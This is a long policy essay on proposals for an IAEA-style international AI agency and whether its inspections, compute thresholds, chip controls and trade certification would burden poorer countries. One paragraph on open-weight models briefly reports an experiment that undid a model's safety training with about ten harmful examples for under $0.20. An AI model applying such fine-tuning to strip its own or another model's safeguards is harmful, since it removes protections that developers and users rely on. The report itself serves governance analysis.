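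An unequal rule can serve the countries it binds. Most NPT parties have neighbours that might have built a bomb, and they are safer because those neighbours did not. They accepted the inequality in 1968 or later, and in 1995 they made the treaty permanent when they could have let it expire. It is hard to call this outside control, except where a country joined under heavy pressure. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a weaker claim to consent, because its customers never agreed to its rules and cannot vote on them.

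The same reasoning applies to AI only as far as inspectors could verify compliance. Afina and Lewis conclude that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI, which lacks the special materials whose traces can reveal a secret weapons programme. If they are right, a country that accepted limits on its own AI would have no reliable way of knowing whether its rivals had done the same, so it would bear the inequality of the nuclear bargain without the assurance that made that bargain worthwhile.

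## Proposals to inspect the largest AI projects

IAEA inspectors track nuclear material, which has no exact counterpart in AI, so an AI agency would need another way to decide which projects to inspect. Six proposals from 2021 to 2024 follow the IAEA model fairly closely but differ on what inspectors should track instead, who should run the agency, and what it should do for countries without large AI companies.

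### What would trigger an inspection

*Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed that an international authority should oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The agency would concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say, which would avoid much of the dispute about Western values.

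Under Belfield's proposal, developers would come under scrutiny if a training run used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about five times the figure he gives for OpenAI's GPT-4. They would notify their own government before the run and might eventually need regulators' approval. An International AI Agency would harmonise the national rules and check that companies and states followed them. At first it would compare companies' conduct with their published safety policies. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually it might visit data centres.

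Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, are less definite. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, described four institutions that could exist separately. The one most like the IAEA, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, would set standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps monitor compliance. Monitoring could range from self-reporting to inspections of large data centres, and the group expected agreement to be harder to reach as monitoring became more intrusive.

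Chesterman (2021), a legal scholar at the National University of Singapore, would restrict AI projects according to their danger instead of their size. His International Artificial Intelligence Agency would enforce a few prohibitions, chiefly on weapons that select and kill targets without meaningful human control and on systems that people might be unable to control or contain. States would also have to ensure that every AI system has a traceable owner, operator or manufacturer who is legally responsible for it. These rules could apply to projects of any size, whether run by a company or an army.

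T20 Brasil, the think-tank forum attached to Brazil's 2024 G20 presidency, published the proposal with the widest reach, a plan for an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the UN ("data-based systems" is its term for AI). The agency would set and monitor standards based on human rights and help approve products for the market. Project Syndicate's *AI Needs UN Oversight* argues for the same agency, with the same role in market approval. That role might extend to a crop-disease app from Nairobi, which a compute threshold would exempt.

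In April 2023 the scientist Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel, then a doctoral student at Stanford, called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency, in a passage Marcus repeats in *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, they mentioned two models, the IAEA, which has a right of inspection, and the gentler International Civil Aviation Organization. They did not say which AI systems inspectors should examine.

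### Who would govern, and what other countries would get

OpenAI's founders thought people around the world should decide democratically on the limits for AI systems, but admitted they did not yet know how to organise this. They did not allocate seats or offer anything specific to countries without AI companies. Marcus and Reuel wanted guidance from governments, large technology companies, non-profits and universities, but did not say how much weight each should have. Reason Foundation's *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI*, a libertarian critique of their plan, warned of a government that could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. This worry is more plausible for an agency that judges everyday uses of AI than for one that inspects a few huge training runs.

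Chesterman proposes the clearest exchange. In Cosmos' *Redlining the robots*, he suggests that countries with advanced AI, such as the United States and China, would share some of the technology in return for a promise not to turn it into weapons. He thinks a ban on autonomous weapons is achievable if it is reciprocal, so the leading states would have to accept the same limit as everyone else. That would be fairer than the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. But he also thinks the IAEA works better because its Board oversees it, rather than the full membership. He admits that it is very hard to accommodate the privileges of powerful states without undermining an institution's legitimacy, and the long fight over seats on the IAEA's Board supports his point.

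Ho and colleagues would put the benefits in a separate body, the Frontier AI Collaborative. It would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly, as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. Membership could also reward states for accepting regulation. Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much, since poorer countries would also need infrastructure, trained people and local businesses able to use the technology. The Collaborative might also spread dangerous systems along with useful ones, a risk the IAEA also runs when it promotes nuclear technology. They think a small membership of leading states could deal with urgent risks faster but might struggle to recruit other countries later.

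Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of Chinese objections to chip controls, fears of Chinese espionage, and general hostility between the United States and China. Members would get help with skills and computing infrastructure. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, they would not sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A country could not protect itself from this restriction by stockpiling chips, because they become outdated too quickly.

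He concedes that critics could accuse the agreement, like the NPT, of creating an unfair divide. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world market, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to get them loosened. This makes the plan better than an indefinite embargo. But he is comparing the treaty with a restriction that some of its own members imposed, which is a weak answer to a country that objects to both.

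| Proposal | Trigger for inspection | Who governs | What non-builders receive | Cost of staying out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High capability or compute | Not settled | Nothing specific | Not stated |
| Marcus and Reuel | Not stated | Governments, companies, non-profits and universities | Shared guidance and auditing tools | Not stated |
| Chesterman | Autonomous weapons and uncontrollable AI | States, with a board like the IAEA's as the model | Shared technology | Loss of the shared technology |
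| Ho and colleagues | Advanced AI, perhaps through large data centres | A small group or a broad membership | Access through a separate body | Possibly loss of AI access or compute |
| Belfield | Training above 10²⁶ operations | Probably American allies | Skills and computing infrastructure | No large imports of the best chips |
| T20 Brasil | Entry to the market | The UN, in partnership with the G20 | Training, investment and technology transfer | Unclear |

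The designs are weakest on how those governed by the rules could change them. Chesterman wants states to review periodically whether progress in AI calls for new limits on research, and T20 Brasil wants regular assessments and feedback from those affected, but neither amounts to a vote.

### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip introduced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format usual for training. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, one chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). A developer would then need about 29,000 chips to reach a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations in that time. Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed.

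*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes two lower thresholds in European rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ as a sign that a model counts as general-purpose AI.

| Threshold | H100 chips needed for 100 days | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | A few very large companies |
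| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | Smaller AI companies and some national programmes |
| 10²³ | 29 | A well-equipped university |

Companies often don't disclose the size and location of their training runs, so a list of countries has to be based on where the chips are. Epoch AI's figures give a fairly clear picture of where the world's AI compute has gone since 2022.

- The United States, with 72%, would be first on the list. Belfield's examples of frontier developers in 2024 were all there or owned by an American company: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta.
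- China, with about 10%, has enough chips for runs of this size, if it joined the agency.
- All other countries share about 18%. The likeliest hosts among them are places where foreign companies build large data centres. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers of advanced chips.

These shares show where such runs are possible, not where companies have carried them out. Even so, the list would probably not include any country in Africa or Latin America. Belfield expects regulators to deal with only five to ten companies worldwide, each training a frontier model once or twice a year.

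Nuclear safeguards fall mainly on states without nuclear weapons. Chesterman points out that the IAEA's own history calls the agency "essentially irrelevant" to the Cold War arms race. An AI agency that could inspect the largest American and Chinese laboratories would cover the main competitors from the start, so its inspections would be less colonial than the IAEA's.

The same feature makes it hard to create, because the most powerful states would have to let inspectors in. Belfield proposes starting without China, which would leave one of the two leading AI powers uninspected. His chip agreement would also spread the burden beyond the handful of companies subject to inspection, because the threat of losing chips would affect every country that wanted a large AI data centre of its own.

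### Whether inspectors could check software

Many specialists doubt that nuclear methods suit AI. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) grants that safeguards give confidence that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons, but thinks AI needs another model. A common objection in the works Hatz reviewed is that software changes quickly and spreads widely. Chips are harder to find than uranium because they are not radioactive. Trained models can also be stolen by copying, which leaves the original in place, while enriched uranium has to be physically removed.

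Belfield answers that training a model takes physical resources, even if the finished model may be intangible. He estimates that by 2030 the largest training run could use tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips and draw five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. An agency could also check chips without seeing what they compute, by sending cryptographic puzzles to chips chosen at random. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared training run. The delay could also help show whether a chip was where its owner said it was. Baker, in a study that Hatz reviews, concludes that verification might be manageable if it concentrates on hardware.

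Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, wants inspectors to make sure that no chips are missing from the largest data centres and that nobody is carrying trained models out on thumb drives. He also wants a highly international staff that almost all parties trust to establish the facts. Such a staff would weaken the objection that the agency is colonial, though it could still be applying rules that a few states wrote.

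The case for monitoring hardware is convincing for large training runs but much weaker for later uses of a model. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, gives the example of a government that tells an advanced AI system to develop biological weapons. The government might use a model it already had, so an agency that wanted to detect such misuse would have to monitor far more computers, including those in countries that had never trained a large model. Weaker verification increases the pressure to extend it to countries that the threshold was meant to exempt.

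### Thresholds and licences for newcomers

Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 10²⁴ in four years. If the inspection threshold stayed the same, a Nigerian laboratory could then match today's leading models without being inspected. But if today's model is dangerous enough to inspect, the later one will be too, and safety concerns will lead to a lower threshold.

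Belfield wants the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. That would be easier on newcomers, but it would leave a growing number of dangerous models uninspected. An agency can't reliably avoid this choice by testing for dangerous abilities instead, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. Whoever can change the threshold therefore chooses between safety and fairness to newcomers, which is a strong reason to give countries without frontier companies a vote on it.

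OpenAI's founders also suggested a limit on how much capability at the frontier may grow each year. Newcomers could catch up if the agency restrained only the leaders, but holding every developer to the same rate would make the present order permanent.

The United States faced this objection in 1946, when it presented the Baruch Plan for an international body with a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to a study by Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz discusses. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

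The cost of a licence is a weaker objection when only the largest projects need one. Belfield argues that compliance would cost a small fraction of the price of a frontier training run, which he expected to reach billions of dollars. Security requirements would be harder to meet. The research organisation RAND defines five levels of protection for AI models, and according to Belfield, no company had reached the third in 2024. At the highest levels, which should withstand other states' spies, companies might need help from their own country's intelligence agencies. A company in California could ask some of the world's best-funded agencies, while one in Kenya or Peru might have to rely on a foreign service, even if its safety tests were subsidised.

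Market approval of the kind T20 Brasil proposes would apply to much smaller companies, for which the cost could matter a great deal. The proposal with the closest links to the Global South could therefore be the hardest on start-ups there, unless approval were cheap and quick for low-risk products. T20 Brasil also promises investment and technology transfer, but that would not help a company still waiting for its product to be approved.

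Belfield also describes a device that would give outsiders more control than any inspector has. It would be built into advanced chips and need regular permission from another party, in the form of a cryptographic signature. Without that permission, the chip would slow down or stop. The device would be useful against smugglers. But if a foreign government or manufacturer held the key, it could shut down a ministry's data centre during an unrelated dispute, which Nkrumah would have recognised as outside control.

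### Open-weight models

Limits on open-weight models could hurt poorer countries even if no inspector visited them. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that these models are among the few practical routes to independent AI for countries that cannot train their own. A public hospital can download a small model, run it on ordinary servers, adapt it to local needs and keep patients' data in the country. It could instead use a foreign company's model over the internet, but it would then depend on that company, even though this option has become very cheap. The price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

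Publishing AI models carries risks. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with as few as ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. A compute threshold would miss this kind of change. The attack also worked on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, of which OpenAI sold customised versions, so Gomes concludes that a ban on publishing models would leave much of the problem in place. Misuse of published models is still harder to stop, because a company can cut off a customer who misuses its closed model, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

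Gomes predicts that bans without a supervised alternative would drive users to foreign cloud companies, smuggled chips and unmonitored software. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. Both show that people evade restrictions, but neither concerns a ban on open-weight models. Gomes also accepts that limits on access can reduce some serious risks.

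His remedy is to leave models open and put safeguards in the chips. New AI chips would contain a tamper-resistant processor that could prove certain facts, for instance that a training run had used less than a given amount of compute, without revealing the model. He proposes three rules to begin with:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models would run only on approved machines, which would prevent unauthorised copying.
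- Chips would report regularly that they complied, and would lose some of their abilities if they failed to.

An international body like the IAEA would set the standards and examine suspicious cases. Regional authorities under the African Union, the South-East Asian group ASEAN or the South American bloc Mercosur would do the checking, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Smaller countries could pool their experts. No government or company could order a shutdown alone, and the rules would lapse unless members renewed them. Gomes warns that without regional institutions, the Global South would get a verification system it "can use but cannot govern".

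This plan gives poorer countries more influence over the rules than any of the six earlier proposals specifies. It would need the cooperation of Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, which makes them. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. The second rule conflicts with his defence of openness, because a model that runs only on approved machines can't be downloaded and used by anybody who wants it. In practice the plan would keep smaller models open and require a form of licence for the most capable ones. Poorer countries would lose less than under a general ban, particularly if the threshold for "most capable" rose as AI advanced.

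### A coalition that starts without everyone

Chesterman and Hall (2026) again called for an agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published in July, just after Altman had proposed a US-led forum. Wendy Hall is a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and both had worked on the UN's advisory body on AI. Their proposed agency is milder than the one Chesterman described in 2021. It would collect evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, help governments build up their regulators, and give states a place to share information about frontier risks.

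They reject the view that China is the main obstacle. They think the main division is between public authority and private power, because every state faces a technology that companies have developed with very little public oversight. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, gives some of the evidence. Companies released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford's AI Index counted for 2022. In 2021 the American government gave academic researchers $1.5 billion for AI work outside defence, about as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. He compares today's technology companies with the East India Company, which had its own army.

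The comparison also shows why a division between public and private power does not replace the one between North and South. The East India Company was both private and a colonial power. Nkrumah likewise thought that a group of financial companies could control a country. The US government can regulate, tax or sue the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, while Ghana's can do little more than decide whether to buy from them. Chesterman and Hall have identified an interest that governments share, but some governments are much better placed to act on it.

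Their second argument is that an agency should not wait for a universal treaty. A coalition of willing states, scientists, civil society groups and responsible companies could start one and gain legitimacy as it grew. The United States and China would be indispensable in the long run but should not be able to delay the start. Their examples of states with the interest and capacity to lead are Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states.

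Chesterman and Hall's list of founding states includes India, Singapore and South Korea, which were all colonies until the middle of the twentieth century. But it has no country from Africa or Latin America, and no poor country apart from India. Even the twelve governments that drafted the IAEA Statute included Brazil and South Africa, which was then under white rule. Chesterman and Hall write that the legitimacy of AI governance depends on being "genuinely inclusive", a standard their founding states do not meet. They praise the UN dialogue in Geneva because every country has a seat there, and they warn that many states will otherwise import rules "with no voice in their making".

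They could fairly answer that the list only gives examples and that an agency needs members with technical skills. The coalition would also have little power to impose anything. Without the United States and China, its members would have less than a fifth of the world's AI compute, so the agency would depend largely on models that companies chose to submit for testing. A poor country that stayed out would lose some advice and training but not access to chips. The plan's treatment of countries that refuse to join is therefore much less open to the charge of neo-colonialism than Belfield's.

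The danger comes later, if the coalition's voluntary standards become conditions for trade or aid. Countries that joined then would find the definitions, the tests and probably the senior posts already settled, as newly independent states did at the IAEA. Chesterman and Hall could amend their proposal to reduce this risk without waiting for all states. Brazil and South Africa already have AI computing for rent on their territory, and Kenya has researchers who work on AI safety. If these three countries helped write the first draft of the rules, and the rules expired after a few years unless a wider membership renewed them, the coalition could start almost as soon and would have a much better claim to be inclusive.

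## Proposals to certify countries and restrict trade with the rest

Chesterman and Hall's coalition would not penalise countries that stayed out. Belfield would withhold large shipments of chips from them. *International Governance of Civilian AI*, by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), goes further and would restrict trade in chips, models and products made with the help of AI. The group has twelve members, mostly from British and American universities and think tanks, with two from Microsoft. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would certify countries' systems of regulation and leave national regulators to oversee the companies.

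### How certification would work

The plan covers civilian AI, above all frontier models that could threaten public safety. It has six steps, and the last two are optional.

1. Countries with leading AI companies set up regulators and help other countries build similar ones by sharing know-how and lending experts.
2. The IAIO and the national regulators agree on minimum standards. A country might have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, any company that trains with a lot of compute, and any data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
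3. The IAIO checks whether a country has put the standards into law and can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries refuse to import AI products if any uncertified country had a part in the supply chain.
5. They also stop exporting chips, models and other AI goods to uncertified countries.
6. A country has to write these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

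The sixth step addresses a common weakness of sanctions: each country would rather leave the cost of punishing an offender to the others. A country that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate. If Kenya had a certificate and Tanzania did not, Kenya would have to turn away Tanzanian AI products whether or not it considered them dangerous. The IAIO would then shape Kenya's trade policy as well as its AI law.

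The import rule could affect far more than software. Trager and colleagues suggest that all AI used in developing a product should have been trained in a certified country. A clothing company that designed its shirts with a model trained in an uncertified neighbouring country could lose its customers abroad, even though the shirts themselves contain no AI. Using an American model would be safer, so the rule would favour the companies that already lead in AI.

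The threshold of 10²⁴ operations is a hundred times lower than Belfield's. About 290 of Nvidia's H100 chips could reach it in 100 days, so it is within range of national programmes and some universities. The group offers the figure only as an example and expects regulators to adjust it as algorithms improve.

National regulators do the inspections because the group thinks an international inspectorate inside the leading laboratories would probably leak their secrets. This makes the plan easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it gives up international inspection of those laboratories, which made some other designs less colonial than the IAEA. Ghana and Bolivia would have no inspectors in California and would have to trust the American regulator and the IAIO's judgement of it.

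### What poorer states would get

A government that could not afford its own technical regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies. The government would still impose any penalties, but it would not have to pay to build a regulator, keep it up to date or protect its data. The IAIO would also send experts to help countries write rules and train staff. The IAIO or a separate body would share safe AI technology, but the plan includes no budget for this and does not specify how much would be shared.

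The offer of help has a good precedent in the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that audits how well governments oversee their airlines. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, specialists from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there, and the country resolved a serious safety concern. The system also includes a threat, because the American aviation regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short of the agency's standards.

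Poorer states would have some say in the IAIO, but how much is unclear. Its board would include countries with and without frontier AI, along with technical experts and civil society. The board might also reserve places for the most advanced countries, as the IAEA's does. Trager and colleagues accept that giving powerful states extra influence can make an institution less fair, but say those states might otherwise stay away. A core group would plan the organisation and settle how it makes its standards. The paper's summary includes countries without frontier AI in that group, but its conclusion mentions only "experts and frontier states" and leaves everyone else to give input.

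### The Financial Action Task Force

The closest precedent is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Like the proposed IAIO, it judges whole countries and relies on others to act on its judgements.

The G7 countries founded the FATF in 1989. After Indonesia joined in 2023, it had 40 members: 38 countries and territories, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Brazil, India, China, Mexico and Saudi Arabia are members, while Russia's membership has been suspended since 2023. South Africa is the only African member. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the FATF's 40 recommendations, most of them through regional bodies that attend its meetings. The members decide by consensus, so most of the governments that follow the rules have no direct part in writing them.

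The FATF publishes a "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring while they correct weaknesses, and a "black list" of high-risk countries, from which it calls on others to protect themselves. In October 2026 the black list consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

In 2000 and 2001, under an earlier system, the FATF listed 23 countries and territories, including the Bahamas, Nauru, Nigeria, the Philippines and Russia. None was a member at the time. It has since listed members too, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, so the countries that write the rules no longer exempt themselves. But the burden is still uneven. In June 2025, 12 of the 24 entries on the grey list were African countries, including South Africa, the continent's only member. The United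 States has never been listed, though its 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for identifying the real owners of companies. Listing depends on how many failings a country has across the whole system, so a big financial centre can avoid it despite one very serious gap.

### What listing costs

The pressure on banks to leave a grey-listed country comes from national regulators and the banks' own caution, and no treaty obliges them to leave. After the October 2026 changes, for instance, the US Treasury's financial crime office told American institutions to consider the FATF's position when reviewing their procedures, as Newsroom America reported. A bank may then ask customers in a listed country for more documents, charge them more, or decide that serving them is not worth the effort.

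The best-known estimate of the damage comes from an International Monetary Fund working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), which covers 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed, or about $6 billion for an economy of $80 billion. This is a fall in foreign investment and lending, so national income would fall by much less. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, so a simple comparison with unlisted ones would exaggerate the effect. To account for this, Kida and Paetzold used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political variables to control for.

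Other estimates agree on the direction but are hard to compare. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer international bank payments, while the number they sent did not change. The Pakistani think tank Tabadlab put Pakistan's losses from grey-listing between 2008 and 2019 at $38 billion. That figure is much less reliable, because Pakistan also went through a financial crisis, terrorism and floods in those years, and their effects are very hard to separate from those of grey-listing. The IMF paper is better evidence that listing usually hurts, but its average is a poor guide to the effect on any one country.

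This damage comes from a list that officially leads only to closer attention. The strict version of the IAIO plan would ban trade in AI goods outright. A ban would affect fewer transactions than a banking problem does, at least until AI is part of most products, but a country could not get around it with extra paperwork.

### Reform under pressure

Defenders of the lists say that listing works. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. The political scientist Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries were more likely than unlisted ones to criminalize the financing of terrorism in line with the FATF's guidelines. Her evidence is stronger because it compares the two groups.

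Recent cases fit the claim. On 30 October 2026 the FATF took Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off the grey list after they strengthened their controls on financial crime (Prickett, 2026, *Enhanced AML/CFT regimes lift Monaco, Bulgaria, Côte d’Ivoire and the DRC off*). Ivory Coast had been on the list for two years (The Rio Times, 2026, *Ivory Coast Exits Money-Laundering Grey List*). The FATF kept Vietnam on the list and warned it about slow reform (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*).

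These reforms may well have been good for the countries concerned. Money launderers help corrupt officials move stolen public funds abroad, which badly hurts citizens of poor countries. But a government that reforms because it is losing investment is still responding to outside pressure. The success of the lists is therefore evidence both that the FATF's rules have merit and that countries find them very hard to ignore. A new law may also achieve little if nobody enforces it, so the FATF assesses results separately, against 11 intended outcomes.

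Developing countries and charities complained for years that the system punished places with small budgets and little dirty money. The FATF has made several changes:

- In 2023 it revised its recommendation on non-profit organisations, which some governments had used as an excuse to harass charities and critics.
- In October 2024 it changed how it chooses countries for the review that can lead to listing. It now concentrates on its own members, high-income countries and those with large financial sectors. It reviews one of the UN's least developed countries only if the risk is significant, and allows it two years to improve first instead of one. The FATF expected this to halve the number of poor countries listed in the next round.
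- In 2025 it began inviting non-members to take part as guests for a year, starting with Senegal and the Cayman Islands.

The 2024 change is the most valuable because it takes into account that a weak regulator in a country with few banks poses little danger to the world. The same reasoning would exempt most poor countries from AI certification until they had large data centres. But the complaints did not have this effect until 24 years after the first lists appeared, and the countries that benefited most still have no vote.

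### The Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron has suggested a trade condition that might be much easier to meet. On 9 November 2026 he brought together about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed that day, along with ten companies and four civil society groups, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The companies included Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. By the next day, the list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, the only African country on it. The US Treasury Secretary took part in the talks, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not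 sign, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026).

The signatories promise a common framework for testing frontier models, a public store of testing tools and results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers also promise to disclose known risks, support independent testing "where appropriate", and be able to shut down models under their control. They are to follow safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. The declaration creates no organisation, sets no common limits on risk and has no penalties, so a country could sign it or ignore it without losing anything. Stanciuc reported that the French safety group CeSIA told journalists the declaration lacked enforcement power.

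According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), Macron argued that accepting the principles should be a condition for access to markets. He made the argument on 23 November in a video message to the UN and Barbados's AI safety summit in Bridgetown, where he also said that 18 heads of state and government had now signed.

If the condition applied to companies, it would resemble ordinary product regulation. Google would have to accept the principles to sell its models in Europe, and most of the burden would fall on large American and Chinese developers. A start-up in Lagos that only adapted other companies' models would have few commitments to make. If the condition applied to countries, governments that had no part in the talks would have to endorse a finished text or their companies would lose customers. The declaration's detailed duties are mostly for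 developers, so applying the condition to companies would suit it better. France could not impose either version alone, because the EU decides its members' trade policy.

The text would also need work before it could serve as a legal condition. The version published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the matters needing urgent results, while the Canadian version omits it. A customs officer or a judge would have to know which text a country had accepted and what counted as breaking it.

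### Whether a country could refuse

How much a country would lose by refusing certification would depend mostly on which other countries joined. A poor country with no AI exports would lose little from other countries' import rules, but the export rules could cut it off from chips, foreign models and perhaps rented computing. It could turn to Chinese chip and cloud companies if China stayed outside, but would have almost no alternative suppliers if China and the United States both joined. The plan works best as a safety measure when all the main suppliers take part, which is also when a country would lose the most by refusing.

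So a small state could not refuse the strict version without heavy losses, and the plan fails here in the same way as the invented Compute Safety Organisation. Its defenders can answer that nobody has a right to buy dangerous equipment from unwilling sellers. That is a good answer for 30,000 advanced chips going to a country with no safety law, but a poor one for a ministry's subscription to a translation model or a few dozen chips in a university laboratory. The export ban could apply only to quantities large enough for frontier training, so that a country that refused certification could still get most of what it uses.

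Wider membership would mainly help countries change the rules. South Africa's membership of the FATF did not keep it off the grey list, nor should it have, and a continent with one seat cannot win many arguments. Trager and colleagues describe a more promising model, the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber. Its assembly has separate environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. An IAIO could have one chamber for countries with frontier AI and another for the rest, and require both to approve a new standard or the removal of a certificate. Countries without frontier AI could then block a trade penalty they thought unfair, but so could the leading powers.

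A dispute over shrimp shows why transition periods matter. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp imports from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its Appellate Body ruled in 1998 that the aim was legitimate but that the United States had discriminated. The United States had given Caribbean and western Atlantic countries three years to adapt but the Asian countries only about four months, and it had insisted on essentially its own method of protecting turtles. It then agreed to accept other methods that worked equally well, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised scheme in 2001.

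The complainants did not belong to the body that certified them, but they won better terms by appealing to another body. A country that lost its AI certificate today could not count on such an appeal, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, when the United States blocked the appointment of new members. The IAIO would therefore need its own appeals panel. The IAIO's rules should also allow every country the same minimum time to adapt, with more for the poorest, and accept different laws that achieve the same level of safety.

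Aid would make certification easier to obtain if it came before the trade restrictions. If monitoring for poorer countries relied on voluntary payments, as the IAEA's technical cooperation does, those countries could lose trade because donors had not paid. Members could prevent this by funding the monitoring from compulsory dues and suspending trade restrictions against any country still waiting for it. Governments that wanted certification could then get it at little cost, but a government's freedom to refuse would still depend on how much trade the others cut off.

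## The UN advisory body, and the panel and dialogue that followed

The UN also considered an AI agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but in 2024 its advisers declined to recommend one for the time being. The General Assembly then created a scientific panel and a yearly conference. Every member state can take part in the conference. Neither the panel nor the conference can force a state to do anything.

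### The advisory body

In 2023, Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, supported an international AI agency. Nabil argued against it in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. He thought that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' lack of AI needed separate remedies, because they belong to arms control, human rights and development respectively. He also doubted that governments agreed enough about AI's long-term risks, whereas they broadly agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is dangerous. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against even a non-binding resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2023. Nabil wanted the UN to concentrate on civilian AI, voluntary frameworks and advice for poorer countries, which is roughly what it went on to do.

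In October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI for a year. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas of Spain and James Manyika of Google. Members included Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, who warns of "colonial AI", and Wendy Hall, who has since joined Chesterman in proposing a coalition. Members served in a personal capacity. Governments had not voted for them and could not instruct them. The terms of reference allowed the body to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency.

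### Countries in all or none of the AI initiatives

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) contains the best-known figures on who takes part in AI governance. The body examined seven initiatives outside the UN:

- the AI principles of the OECD and of the G20
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention
- a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum
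- a statement by G7 ministers
- the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States belonged to all seven, while 118 of the UN's 193 member states belonged to none.

| UN regional group | Countries | In none of the seven | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
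| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |
| **All** | **193** | **118** | **61%** |

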